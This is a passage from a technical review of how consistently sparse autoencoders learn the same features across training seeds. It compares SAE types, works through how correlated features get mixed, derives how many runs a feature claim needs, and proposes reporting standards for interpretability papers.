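Another approach gives the latents a fixed order. In *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), Wang, Quach and colleagues train the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a longer run of latents from the start of the list, and so on. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

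where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Swapping latents 5 and 900 would now change the loss, so their positions are no longer arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the method as improving consistency.

Removing the arbitrary order of latents doesn't alone raise a matched score, because matching rules already ignore position. Ordering helps only if it also narrows which features a run can learn. It may not always do this, because Matryoshka SAEs, which also train nested sets of latents, had the lowest dictionary agreement of the seven types that Choi and colleagues compared.

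Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight in the loss to errors in directions where the activations vary little, because unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction. This could reduce the share of unstable latents, but it made explained variance much worse.

### Combining several runs

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combine several SAEs instead of trying to make one run more reliable. Bagging pools all the latents from independently seeded SAEs. Boosting trains each new SAE on the part of the activations that the earlier ones failed to reconstruct.

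Bagging can raise agreement without making any individual run more reliable. A feature with a 30% chance of appearing in one run has a

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

chance of appearing somewhere in a bag of eight. Two bags would therefore nearly always share it. But each bag would also contain up to eight near-copies of every stable feature, along with all the latents that appeared only once.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed the copies and most of the one-off latents. Their construction works as follows:

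1. Go through the decoder vectors of several SAEs trained with different seeds, and drop any vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool.
2. For each remaining vector, calculate the share of the source runs that contain a match.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 vectors that recur most often, and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one and had far fewer unstable latents. This took only a modest number of source SAEs. An SAE initialized from the least recurrent vectors did worse than one initialized randomly and trained for the same time.

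In one construction, the least recurrent vectors selected had a reappearance probability of only about 0.3. This is expected because the 96-seed results imply at most about 9,000 stable features, too few to fill a dictionary of 16,384. A smaller pooled dictionary could be more selective. The final training also lowered the reappearance probability of some latents, which suggests that directions that don't recur can still help reconstruction.

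The construction avoids the usual trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but it requires several training runs. Its features were also selected because they recurred in the source runs, so some agreement with those runs is guaranteed. A stronger test would be to build two pooled dictionaries from separate groups of seeds and compare them.

### Comparing the methods

The best direct comparison comes from Choi and colleagues, who used the same models, data and scoring for all seven types of SAE. Each agreement score below is an average over four models and nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. The training times, in microseconds, are for the largest dictionary on Pythia-160M.

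| SAE type | Decoder similarity | Correlation of activations | Usable latents | Training time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% | 0.97 |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% | 1.05 |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% | 1.40 |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% | 2.02 |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% | 7.14 |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 98% | 1.03 |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% | 10.45 |

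MP-SAE chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones did not. It nearly matches ConSDL on decoder similarity, but a quarter of its latents are dead or duplicated, and the activations of its matched latents correlate poorly.

The result for iSAE conflicts with Nelson and colleagues' finding that iSAE's activations agreed better than TopK's. Sign differences may explain part of the conflict. Two bidirectional latents can represent the same thing with opposite directions and opposite activations, in which case their activations have a correlation of −1 unless the sign of one latent is flipped. Nelson and colleagues aligned the signs, but Choi and colleagues do not describe doing so.

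The other figures don't belong in this table. The 35% for weight regularisation is a share of surviving latents under a strict threshold, not an average similarity. The 0.87 for bidirectional latents comes from one dictionary size and one sparsity level. The figures for pooled dictionaries are reappearance probabilities, which depend on the 0.7 threshold. Weight regularisation, archetypal SAEs, ordered latents, ensembles and pooled dictionaries have no results under this common protocol, so they can't be ranked against ConSDL.

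### How every run can agree on a wrong answer

The easiest way to get perfect agreement is to use the same seed every time, but we learn nothing about the language model from it. Some methods that couple runs have a milder version of this problem. Jedryszek and Crook describe one, mutual feature regularisation, that trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to converge on similar features. It may well find better features, but the SAEs' agreement is no longer independent evidence, just as agreement between laboratories wouldn't be if they had compared readings before submitting them.

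A constraint can also lead independent runs to the same wrong answer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE with the wrong number of active latents mixes correlated features. An example with two features can be worked out by hand.

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors. Out of every 100 tokens, 20 contain only $f_1$, 10 contain only $f_2$, 10 contain both and 60 contain neither. The features are correlated, because independent features with these frequencies would occur together on only six tokens. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token, so $k = 1$.

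Suppose the SAE learns the true features. It perfectly reconstructs every token that has only one feature, but it must leave out one feature on each of the ten tokens that have both, so the total squared error is 10.

Now tilt the second latent's decoder vector towards $f_1$ by an angle $\theta$:

$$d_2 = \cos\theta\, f_2 + \sin\theta\, f_1$$

If this latent handles the tokens with $f_2$ alone and the tokens with both, the total error becomes

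$$10\sin^2\theta + 10\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the error on tokens with only $f_2$, which the tilted vector no longer fits exactly. The second is the error on tokens with both. The sum is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 2$, which gives a tilt of about 32° and an error of 3.8. The wrong dictionary has less than half the error of the true one.

Tilting the first latent instead can't reduce the error below 5.9, because $f_1$ occurs alone more often. So there is one best dictionary, and every run that trains successfully will learn it. The seeds agree perfectly but are all wrong by 32° (perfect precision, poor trueness), so training more of them wouldn't reveal this.

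A matching threshold of 0.7 wouldn't expose the error even if we knew the true features. The cosine of 32° is 0.85, so the tilted latent would count as a match for $f_2$. The tilt in this example cannot exceed 45°, however rarely $f_2$ occurs alone, and the cosine of 45° is 0.707, which is still above the threshold.

Setting $k$ too high causes a different problem. With $k = 2$, the true features reconstruct every token, but so does any more widely spread pair of directions with $f_1$ and $f_2$ between them. Many dictionaries therefore reconstruct the tokens equally well, and different seeds may learn different ones. Reducing $k$ from 2 to 1 would improve agreement by making every run wrong in the same way, so the higher agreement at low $k$ on GPT-2 is not evidence that the features at low $k$ are more accurate.

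### Checking against planted features

Across 16 synthetic settings, Choi and colleagues found that agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the planted features, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for activations. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including the hardest, where the average similarity to the planted features was 0.36 for TopK and 0.17 for ReLU.

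These results support using agreement as a rough guide to accuracy, but they don't cover the kind of error in the two-feature example. Each planted feature fired independently, so the SAEs had no correlated features to mix. The researchers also knew that about 60 features were active at a time, which nobody knows for a real model, and they chose the TopK setting that performed best out of 60, 90 and 120.

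Success on synthetic data may not carry over either. Nelson and colleagues reached near-perfect agreement on synthetic data with randomly planted directions, but not on Pythia. When the planted directions were clustered, so that some were alike, the similarity between runs fell to 0.93. A convincing synthetic test would therefore include correlated and similar features, and would also try wrong values of $k$.

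SAE researchers could also borrow a check from drug laboratories, which add a known amount of a substance to a real sample and measure how much they recover. The researchers would add a new direction to stored activations on chosen tokens, then train several SAEs to see whether they recover it. If they chose tokens on which an existing feature often fires, they could also test whether the SAEs mix it with that feature. This would show how well training recovers an added feature from realistic activations, though the model's own features might be harder to recover.

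### Checking against labels and interventions

Researchers can also test latents against concepts people have already labelled. In sparse probing, they take texts with and without a concept, find the latent whose activation differs most between the two groups, and measure how well it separates new texts. Choi and colleagues did this for 113 yes/no tasks, using a score where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

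Agreement across seeds was a poor predictor of how well an SAE isolated known concepts. On GPT-2, MP-SAE had an average decoder similarity of 0.86 across seeds, compared with 0.65 for Matryoshka. Yet with the largest dictionaries, the best single latent scored 0.67 for MP-SAE and 0.74 for Matryoshka. ConSDL, which had the highest agreement of all, also scored 0.74. The mismatch isn't universal, since MP-SAE did much better on image models.

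Probing can also miss a wrong direction. In the two-feature example, the tilted latent fires on exactly the tokens that contain $f_2$, so it would get a perfect score as a detector for $f_2$. The fault shows up in the other latent, which points exactly along $f_1$ but misses the ten tokens that contain both features, a third of the tokens with $f_1$. Researchers would need labels for both concepts to notice the fault.

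Interventions test what a latent does as well as when it fires. SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, includes two that use classifiers trained on the model's activations. Spurious correlation removal checks whether deleting latents for a misleading cue stops a classifier from relying on that cue. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting latents for one concept harms the classifier for that concept but not the classifiers for other concepts.

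Methods that raise agreement haven't clearly improved these scores:

| SAE | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, standard TopK | 0.269 | 0.107 |
| GPT-2, pooled features | 0.258 | 0.090 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| Pythia-160M, bidirectional latents | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| Pythia-160M, bidirectional with overlap penalty | 0.348 | 0.043 |

The first two rows are from Gerasimov and colleagues and the rest are from Nelson and colleagues, and the two groups' scores shouldn't be compared. The pooled SAE did slightly better on two other tests, scoring 0.673 against 0.656 on sparse probing and 0.850 against 0.818 on automatic explanations. Nelson and colleagues point out that testing by deleting a latent may favour TopK, because zero clearly means a concept is absent only when activations can't be negative.

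Steering is a more direct intervention. Jedryszek and Crook added a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations while it generated text, and a language model judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's explanation. Weight regularisation raised the success rate from 6.3% to 13.0%. But 115 of the 300 regularised latents they sampled had no valid explanation and were not tested, whereas all 300 ordinary latents were. If the untested latents counted as failures, the regularised rate would be 72 successes in 900 attempts, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could be due to chance. Regularisation may improve steering with the latents that have explanations, but the evidence that it improves the dictionary as a whole is weak.

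In the two-feature example, an intervention could expose the tilted latent. On a token that contains only $f_2$, deleting the latent's contribution removes 72% of $f_2$ and also subtracts 0.45 units of $f_1$. Researchers who measured only the effect on $f_2$ would consider this a success. To catch the error, they would also have to measure the effect on concepts that often occur with the target concept.

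## Setting the agreement rate a feature needs to count as a finding

SAE researchers have no agreed rate at which a feature must reappear across training runs to count as a finding, and none of the main studies of SAE agreement sets one. Chemists, by contrast, judge a method against past trials or fixed regulatory limits. A cosine similarity of 0.7 and a reappearance probability of 95% appear often in SAE research, but researchers chose them for their own experiments, not as general standards. An average similarity of 0.80 also appears often, but it is a result, not a threshold.

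### Where the familiar numbers come from

The 0.7 threshold spread largely because researchers copied it from earlier papers, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is the right value. Paulo and Belrose plotted how the shared fraction changed with the threshold and settled on 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook followed them, as did Ghosh and colleagues. Gerasimov and colleagues took the value from Leask and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues took it from Gerasimov and colleagues.

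It is too low for claims about what a latent does. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether deleting a latent and deleting its match in another seed's SAE change a model's output in the same way. The experiment used ReLU SAEs on two image models, with five seeds in each of three settings. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each with its one-to-one match in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. If $\delta$ is the change in output from deleting the first latent and $\delta'$ the change from deleting its match, the output error is

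$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

summed over a set of test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match whose deletion has the same effect at half the strength just passes.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or matched latents to an SAE with random decoder directions. These pairs include poor matches, so the percentages don't show how often a match above 0.7 would pass. Li's cheaper version of the test does bear on that. It compares what the two latents add at the layer where the SAE was trained, and its error is

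$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, at $r = c\rho$. When $c$ is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, twice the limit, even if the two latents fire on exactly the same tokens. Passing requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. The cheaper test misjudged at most 1.3% of a setting's pairs on the first set of test images, so latents that only just match at 0.7 will rarely be interchangeable in their effects.

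Song and colleagues measured an average PW-MCC of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, after choosing the training settings with the highest agreement for each type of SAE. This result shows what tuning achieved on one model, but it doesn't establish how much agreement a finding needs.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature "stable" above a 95% cutoff, which they chose to separate the features at the top of their distribution. Lim and colleagues call a latent "stable" if it has a match in both of two other seeds. A feature that returns only half the time would pass that test a quarter of the time.

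### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a feature has reappearance probability $p$. If the runs are independent, it returns in all of $n$ new runs with probability $p^n$. The 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value that makes this probability exactly 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

A feature with a smaller $p$ would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time.

| New runs, all with the feature | 95% lower bound on $p$ |
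|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

At least five runs are needed to put the lower bound above one half, and so to support the claim that most runs would find the feature. Calling a single feature stable in the sense that at least 95% of runs would find it, with 95% confidence, takes 59 runs without a miss. A single miss lowers the bound for ten runs from 0.74 to 0.61, and raises the number of runs needed to reach 0.90 from 29 to 46.

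Estimating an average over a whole dictionary takes far fewer runs. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a steady estimate of the mean PW-MCC, because each comparison averages over thousands of latents.

The bounds also assume that the researcher chose the feature before looking at the runs that test it. Take 1,000 features that each return half the time. The expected number that return in all five new runs is

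$$1000 \times 0.5^5 \approx 31$$

A researcher who selected those 31 features after seeing the results and gave each a lower bound of 0.55 would be wrong about all of them. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing features with one set of runs and testing them with new ones. About one of the 31 would pass the same test in another five runs.

Fresh runs don't remove the problem entirely if the researcher tests several features. If ten features each appear in half of all runs, there is a 27% chance that at least one appears in all five fresh runs. Dividing the 5% by the number of features tested corrects for this. For ten features, each must then appear in all of eight fresh runs, instead of five, to put its bound above one half.

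Training runs take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to test the most promising features first. The six single-run statistics that Lim and colleagues used to predict stability could help identify those features, because a predictor fitted on one model can work on others. The predictor they fitted on Pythia-70M ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 85% of the time on Pythia-160M, almost as often as one fitted on Pythia-160M's own labels. On GPT-2, it did so 77% of the time when they rescaled the statistics to that model, but only 41% of the time, worse than guessing, when they didn't. A predictor's score still isn't evidence that a particular feature will reappear in another run.

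Another easy mistake is to count pairs of runs as separate experiments. Six SAEs form 15 pairs. If all six contain a feature, all 15 pairs agree, and entering 15 in the formula gives a lower bound of 0.82. But a researcher who found the feature in the first SAE has only five new runs, so the correct bound is 0.55.

Averages over pairs have the same problem. Nine SAEs form 36 pairs, and each SAE is in eight of them, so one badly trained SAE lowers the agreement in eight comparisons. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore treats statistics from pairs of seeds as dependent. A simple check is to leave out each run in turn, recompute the average, and see how much it changes.

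### A different bar for each claim

How often a feature must return depends on what the researcher wants to say about it. The bars in this table are proposals:

| Claim | What has to recur | Proposed bar |
|---|---|---|
| This SAE works as a monitor or steering tool | Nothing, since the SAE is fixed | Good performance on new data |
| The model represents X | One feature | Lower bound above 0.5; 0.9 if other work will rely on it |
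| A mechanism runs through several features | The whole set and its links, in the same run | The same, counting the mechanism as one result |
| This is the full list of features | Nearly every latent | A new run adds almost nothing |
| The model has no feature for X | The absence | Many empty runs, and proof that the search works |

A company that uses a latent to flag fraudulent messages never retrains the SAE, so the latent flags the same messages whether or not another seed would have learned it. The company needs to know how well the latent performs on new messages and whether a simpler classifier would do better.

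Repeat training matters if the company says that its recipe produces good monitors. Even then, the runs need to produce similar performance, not the same latent. Ghosh and colleagues found that the best single latent for a concept separated texts about as well after 5 million training tokens as after 500 million, although few individual latents matched. Their scores for unlearning, which suppresses latents to remove knowledge of a topic, varied much more with the amount of data and the settings. A recipe for unlearning therefore needs more testing than a recipe for detecting concepts.

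If most runs don't find a feature X, the seed explains the latent better than the model does. Claiming that the model represents X therefore seems to require, at minimum, a lower bound on the agreement rate above 0.5, which takes five fresh runs without a miss. A feature that other researchers will build on should have a lower bound of 0.9, which takes 29 runs without a miss. A match should require similar firing as well as similar direction. Finding the feature at a second dictionary size or with another type of SAE would also help, because the claim is about the model rather than one way of training an SAE.

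Claims about mechanisms are much harder to support. Suppose an explanation of some behaviour runs through ten features, and each returns 90% of the time. If they return independently, all ten return together with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

so about two thirds of new runs would lack at least one part. Independence is only a guess. If the misses all fell in the same few bad runs, the whole set would return 90% of the time, and if every miss fell in a different run, it might never return complete.

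If the ten features reappear independently, each needs a reappearance probability of about 0.99 for the full set to reappear 90% of the time. Showing that for each feature separately would take nearly 300 runs. Testing the mechanism as a whole, by checking whether each new SAE contains all ten features with the same links between them, takes far fewer. Twenty-nine successes in 29 runs would give a lower bound of 0.90 for the whole mechanism, without assuming that its parts reappear independently.

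A mechanism with fewer parts is also more likely to reappear in full in another run. Three features that each reappear 90% of the time will all reappear together 73% of the time. Researchers can sometimes shorten a mechanism by describing groups of latents instead of single ones, since a feature that splits in another run would still count as present. Li's experiment included a way to test this. It replaced a latent with up to eight latents from the other SAE whose combined contribution came closest to the original's, and compared the effect of deleting the group with that of deleting the original.

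### Claims to have the full list

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 30% of the population. The same method, called capture–recapture, gives a rough estimate of how many features there are to find. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ features in two dictionaries and $m$ in both, the estimate is

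$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The two Llama SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared had 131,072 latents each and shared 30% of them, so

$$\hat{N} = \frac{131{,}072^2}{0.30 \times 131{,}072} \approx 437{,}000$$

Each dictionary would contain 30% of those features, and the two together would contain 51%.

The estimate relies on four assumptions:

- There is a fixed set of features, and both SAEs draw from it.
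- What one run finds doesn't affect what the other finds.
- Every feature is equally likely to appear in a run.
- The matching rule recognises every shared feature and never pairs two different ones.

The equal-chance assumption is wrong, because some features return in nearly every run and others in hardly any. If feature $i$ appears in a run with probability $p_i$, then a dictionary contains about $\sum p_i$ features and two dictionaries share about $\sum p_i^2$. The estimate therefore comes to

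$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{\left(\sum p_i\right)^2}{\sum p_i^2} \le N$$

where $N$ is the true number. The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal only when all the $p_i$ are the same. Features that are easy to find turn up in both dictionaries, which makes the overlap large and the population look small. This is why 437,000 is a lower bound if the other assumptions hold.

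The estimate was too low for the Pythia runs. Two of the nine SAEs shared 42% of their latents, which gives an estimate of 78,000 features, but about 103,000 latents appeared in only one of the nine.

Matching errors can instead make the estimate too high. If some shared features failed the strict rule and the true overlap in Llama were 40%, the estimate would drop to 328,000. The estimate also assumes a fixed set of features, but if some latents are arbitrary axes within a shared subspace, there is no definite number to count.

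A more direct test of completeness is to measure what share of a new run's latents are missing from earlier runs. On Pythia, about a third of an SAE's latents were still new after eight other runs, so a list pooled from those eight could not have been close to complete. No published SAE comes close to supporting a claim of completeness, which would require the share of new latents to fall almost to zero and stay there as the dictionary grows, since larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones lack.

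### Claims that a feature is absent

If $n$ runs all lack a feature for X, the 95% upper bound on the probability that another run would have one is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This bound is 0.45 after five runs and 0.10 after 29. So an auditor who checks five dictionaries and finds no feature for lying hasn't ruled out one that appears in 40% of runs.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor would recognise the feature on sight. Suppose a feature for lying appears in 90% of runs, but the search notices it only half the time, perhaps because its automatic explanation mentions "denials" instead. The chance of finding it in any one run is then 45%, and the chance of finding nothing in five runs is

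$$0.55^5 \approx 0.05$$

instead of one in 100,000 with a perfect search. Auditors should therefore test the search on features that they already know are in the dictionaries, and report how many it finds.

Even a thorough search of many dictionaries shows only that SAEs of this kind rarely isolate X. The model could still represent X across several latents, or in a way that the SAE can't capture. Auditors can check with a classifier trained on labelled examples. If it can read X from the activations, the information is there even if no latent isolates it. If the classifier fails too, the evidence that X is absent is stronger, though the model might still represent X in a form that this kind of classifier can't read.

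### Whether a finding needs agreement at all

Researchers disagree about how much agreement between runs matters. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) take the most demanding view. In *Position*, they called consistency a "prerequisite for the scientific validity and practical utility" of SAE features. They argued that if every run produces a new dictionary, findings are hard to replicate and researchers have to relabel the features each time. They added that when an SAE is trained on private data, outsiders can't check its features against that data, so recurrence across runs is one of their few reasons to trust the features.

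The version published in 2026 is less demanding. It recommends reporting consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity, especially for new architectures and for SAEs that many projects will share. One-off applied projects can use their compute for other things if they list the missing measurement as a limitation. This position is easier to defend, because a fraud monitor, for example, can be useful even if it isn't reproducible. The argument about wasted labelling is still a good one for shared SAEs, because a feature that reappears in the next release can keep its label.

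Paulo and Belrose regard feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can themselves be divided further. On this view, two runs can find different features without conflicting, just as one map can divide a country by climate and another by language. That seems right for a dictionary as a whole, and it explains why nobody should treat one as a complete list of features. But many latents in the GPT-2 study returned in nearly every run, and far fewer did when the model had random weights. Some of the divisions therefore seem to depend on what the model has learned, and repeat runs can help identify them.

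Task scores can't show which latents belong to the model, since two SAEs with few matching latents can score about equally well. A practitioner might still say, with good reason, that success on a task is the only test that matters, because tasks measure what users care about and a feature could appear in every run without being useful for anything. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicit reproducibility checks whenever researchers use individual latents "as scientific objects". For other uses, they see no need to train on the largest available dataset.

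Researchers should wait for better tools before claiming that a list of a model's features is complete or that a feature is absent. Applying the same rule to features that already return in nearly every run would be unnecessarily strict. Researchers would also need to measure agreement between runs, and check that the runs don't all share the same error, before they could tell whether a new tool is better.

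Some claims may also hold even if no particular latent reappears. Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) offer a possible example in *PHYSSAE*. They studied physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to solve a physics equation by penalising outputs that violate it. They trained three networks on each of six equations and three SAEs on each network.

After one-to-one matching, decoder vectors from SAEs trained with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of about 0.35, and only 1–2% of pairs were above 0.7. The chance formula gives about 0.31 for 512 latents in 128 dimensions, so these dictionaries were only slightly more alike than random ones would be.

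Yet some latents closely followed known physical quantities. In a network that modelled a moving wave pulse, one latent's activation correlated at 0.83 with the pulse, and deleting the latent changed the output mainly along the pulse's path. Across the six equations, 80% of a deletion's effect fell, on average, within 17–48% of the space and time the network covered. For principal components, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, the range was 41–75%. Patil and colleagues conclude that this localisation is a stable property of the network, even though the latents responsible for it are not.

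The experiment doesn't show whether localisation survives a change of SAE seed, because it compared separately trained networks and, according to the published procedure, used only the first of each network's three SAEs for the deletions. The paper also reports that the spread between networks was below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but its table of results lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, which may include differences between physical quantities.

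The comparison with control latents is also unclear. The paper defines the score so that a negative value means the chosen latents are more localised than the controls, but then counts positive values as favourable. By its definition, the controls were more localised for four of the six equations.

The idea is still plausible and would be easy to test. For each new SAE, a researcher would find the latent that best tracks the pulse on one part of the data, delete that latent on another part, and check whether the effect stays near the pulse. Each SAE either passes or fails, so the formula for $p_{\text{low}}$ applies as before. The SAEs would still need to agree, but only on the localised effect. Researchers whose latents don't reappear in other runs can look for a broader statement that holds in every run, as long as they test it on runs they didn't use to form it.

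### One claim from protocol to verdict

Suppose a team trains an SAE with 16,384 latents on a language model and finds one that fires on expired deadlines, as in "the offer ended on Friday". The team wants to claim that the model represents expired deadlines and that deleting the feature has a consistent effect on the model's output.

Before training anything else, the team writes down a protocol:

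1. **Bar.** Most runs of this recipe should find the feature, so the lower bound must be above 0.5. The team will train ten new SAEs, each with its own starting weights and data order. Nine returns out of ten would pass, with a bound of 0.61. Eight would just miss, with a bound of 0.49.
2. **Matching rule.** A return requires a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 and an activation correlation of at least 0.5, on text that no SAE has trained on.
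3. **Effect.** The second claim also requires an output error of at most 0.25, Li's limit, on the same text. It needs nine passes too.
4. **Exclusions.** The team will discard a run only if its explained variance is more than five percentage points below that of the first SAE, and will train a replacement.
5. **Control.** The team will repeat the comparison with shuffled matches to see how often unrelated latents pass.

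Ten runs are a compromise. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.9 has a 74% chance of passing if at most one miss is allowed in ten runs, and a 59% chance if no misses are allowed in five.

Suppose all ten SAEs contain a latent with a similar direction. In one SAE, that latent fires on endings of every kind, including the ends of films and marriages, and the activation correlation is only 0.3, so only the other nine count as returns. The latent passes the deletion test in six runs, and no shuffled match passes any of the tests.

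The first claim meets its threshold. The team can write that SAEs trained with this recipe usually find a feature for expired deadlines, since the feature returned in nine of ten fresh runs, which gives a lower bound of 0.61. The second claim fails because six out of ten gives a lower bound of only 0.30. In the other runs, two latents may each produce part of the effect, so deleting one removes only its part. The team could test this by deleting groups of latents, but a proper test would need new runs because the idea came from these ten.

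The conclusion has two limits that more seeds wouldn't remove. The ten runs only measure how repeatable the feature is with this recipe, so the team would need to test other dictionary sizes and SAE types before making a broader claim. The latent could also mix the feature with the past tense in all ten runs, so the team should check how deleting it affects past-tense sentences without a deadline.

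### What a paper should report

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation* recommends that benchmarks report reconstruction, decoder matching against a random baseline, agreement between activations on new data, and a check against known features or a practical task. The random baseline matters because reconstruction can be misleading. In short training runs, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder vector similarity was still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries.

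A paper that makes a claim about a particular feature should also give the details that readers need to judge that claim:

- **The claim.** Whether it concerns one SAE, a training recipe or the language model, and what would have counted as failure.
- **The runs.** How many SAEs the researchers trained, how many they excluded and why, what the seed controlled, and whether any runs shared starting weights.
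- **The matching rule.** Which vectors it compared, the threshold, whether matches were one-to-one, and a plot of all the similarities.
- **The selection.** How the researchers chose the feature, how many others they considered, and which runs they kept for testing.
- **The count.** The number of fresh runs in which the feature returned, out of the total, with a lower bound based on runs and not pairs.
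- **The effect.** How often deleting the matched latent changed the model in the same way, if the claim is about what the feature does.
- **The conditions.** Which model, layer, text, dictionary size and sparsity the result covers, and which of these the researchers varied.

Researchers who can do only one run can still fill in most of this list. For the count, they would write that they haven't tested whether the feature reappears in other runs.
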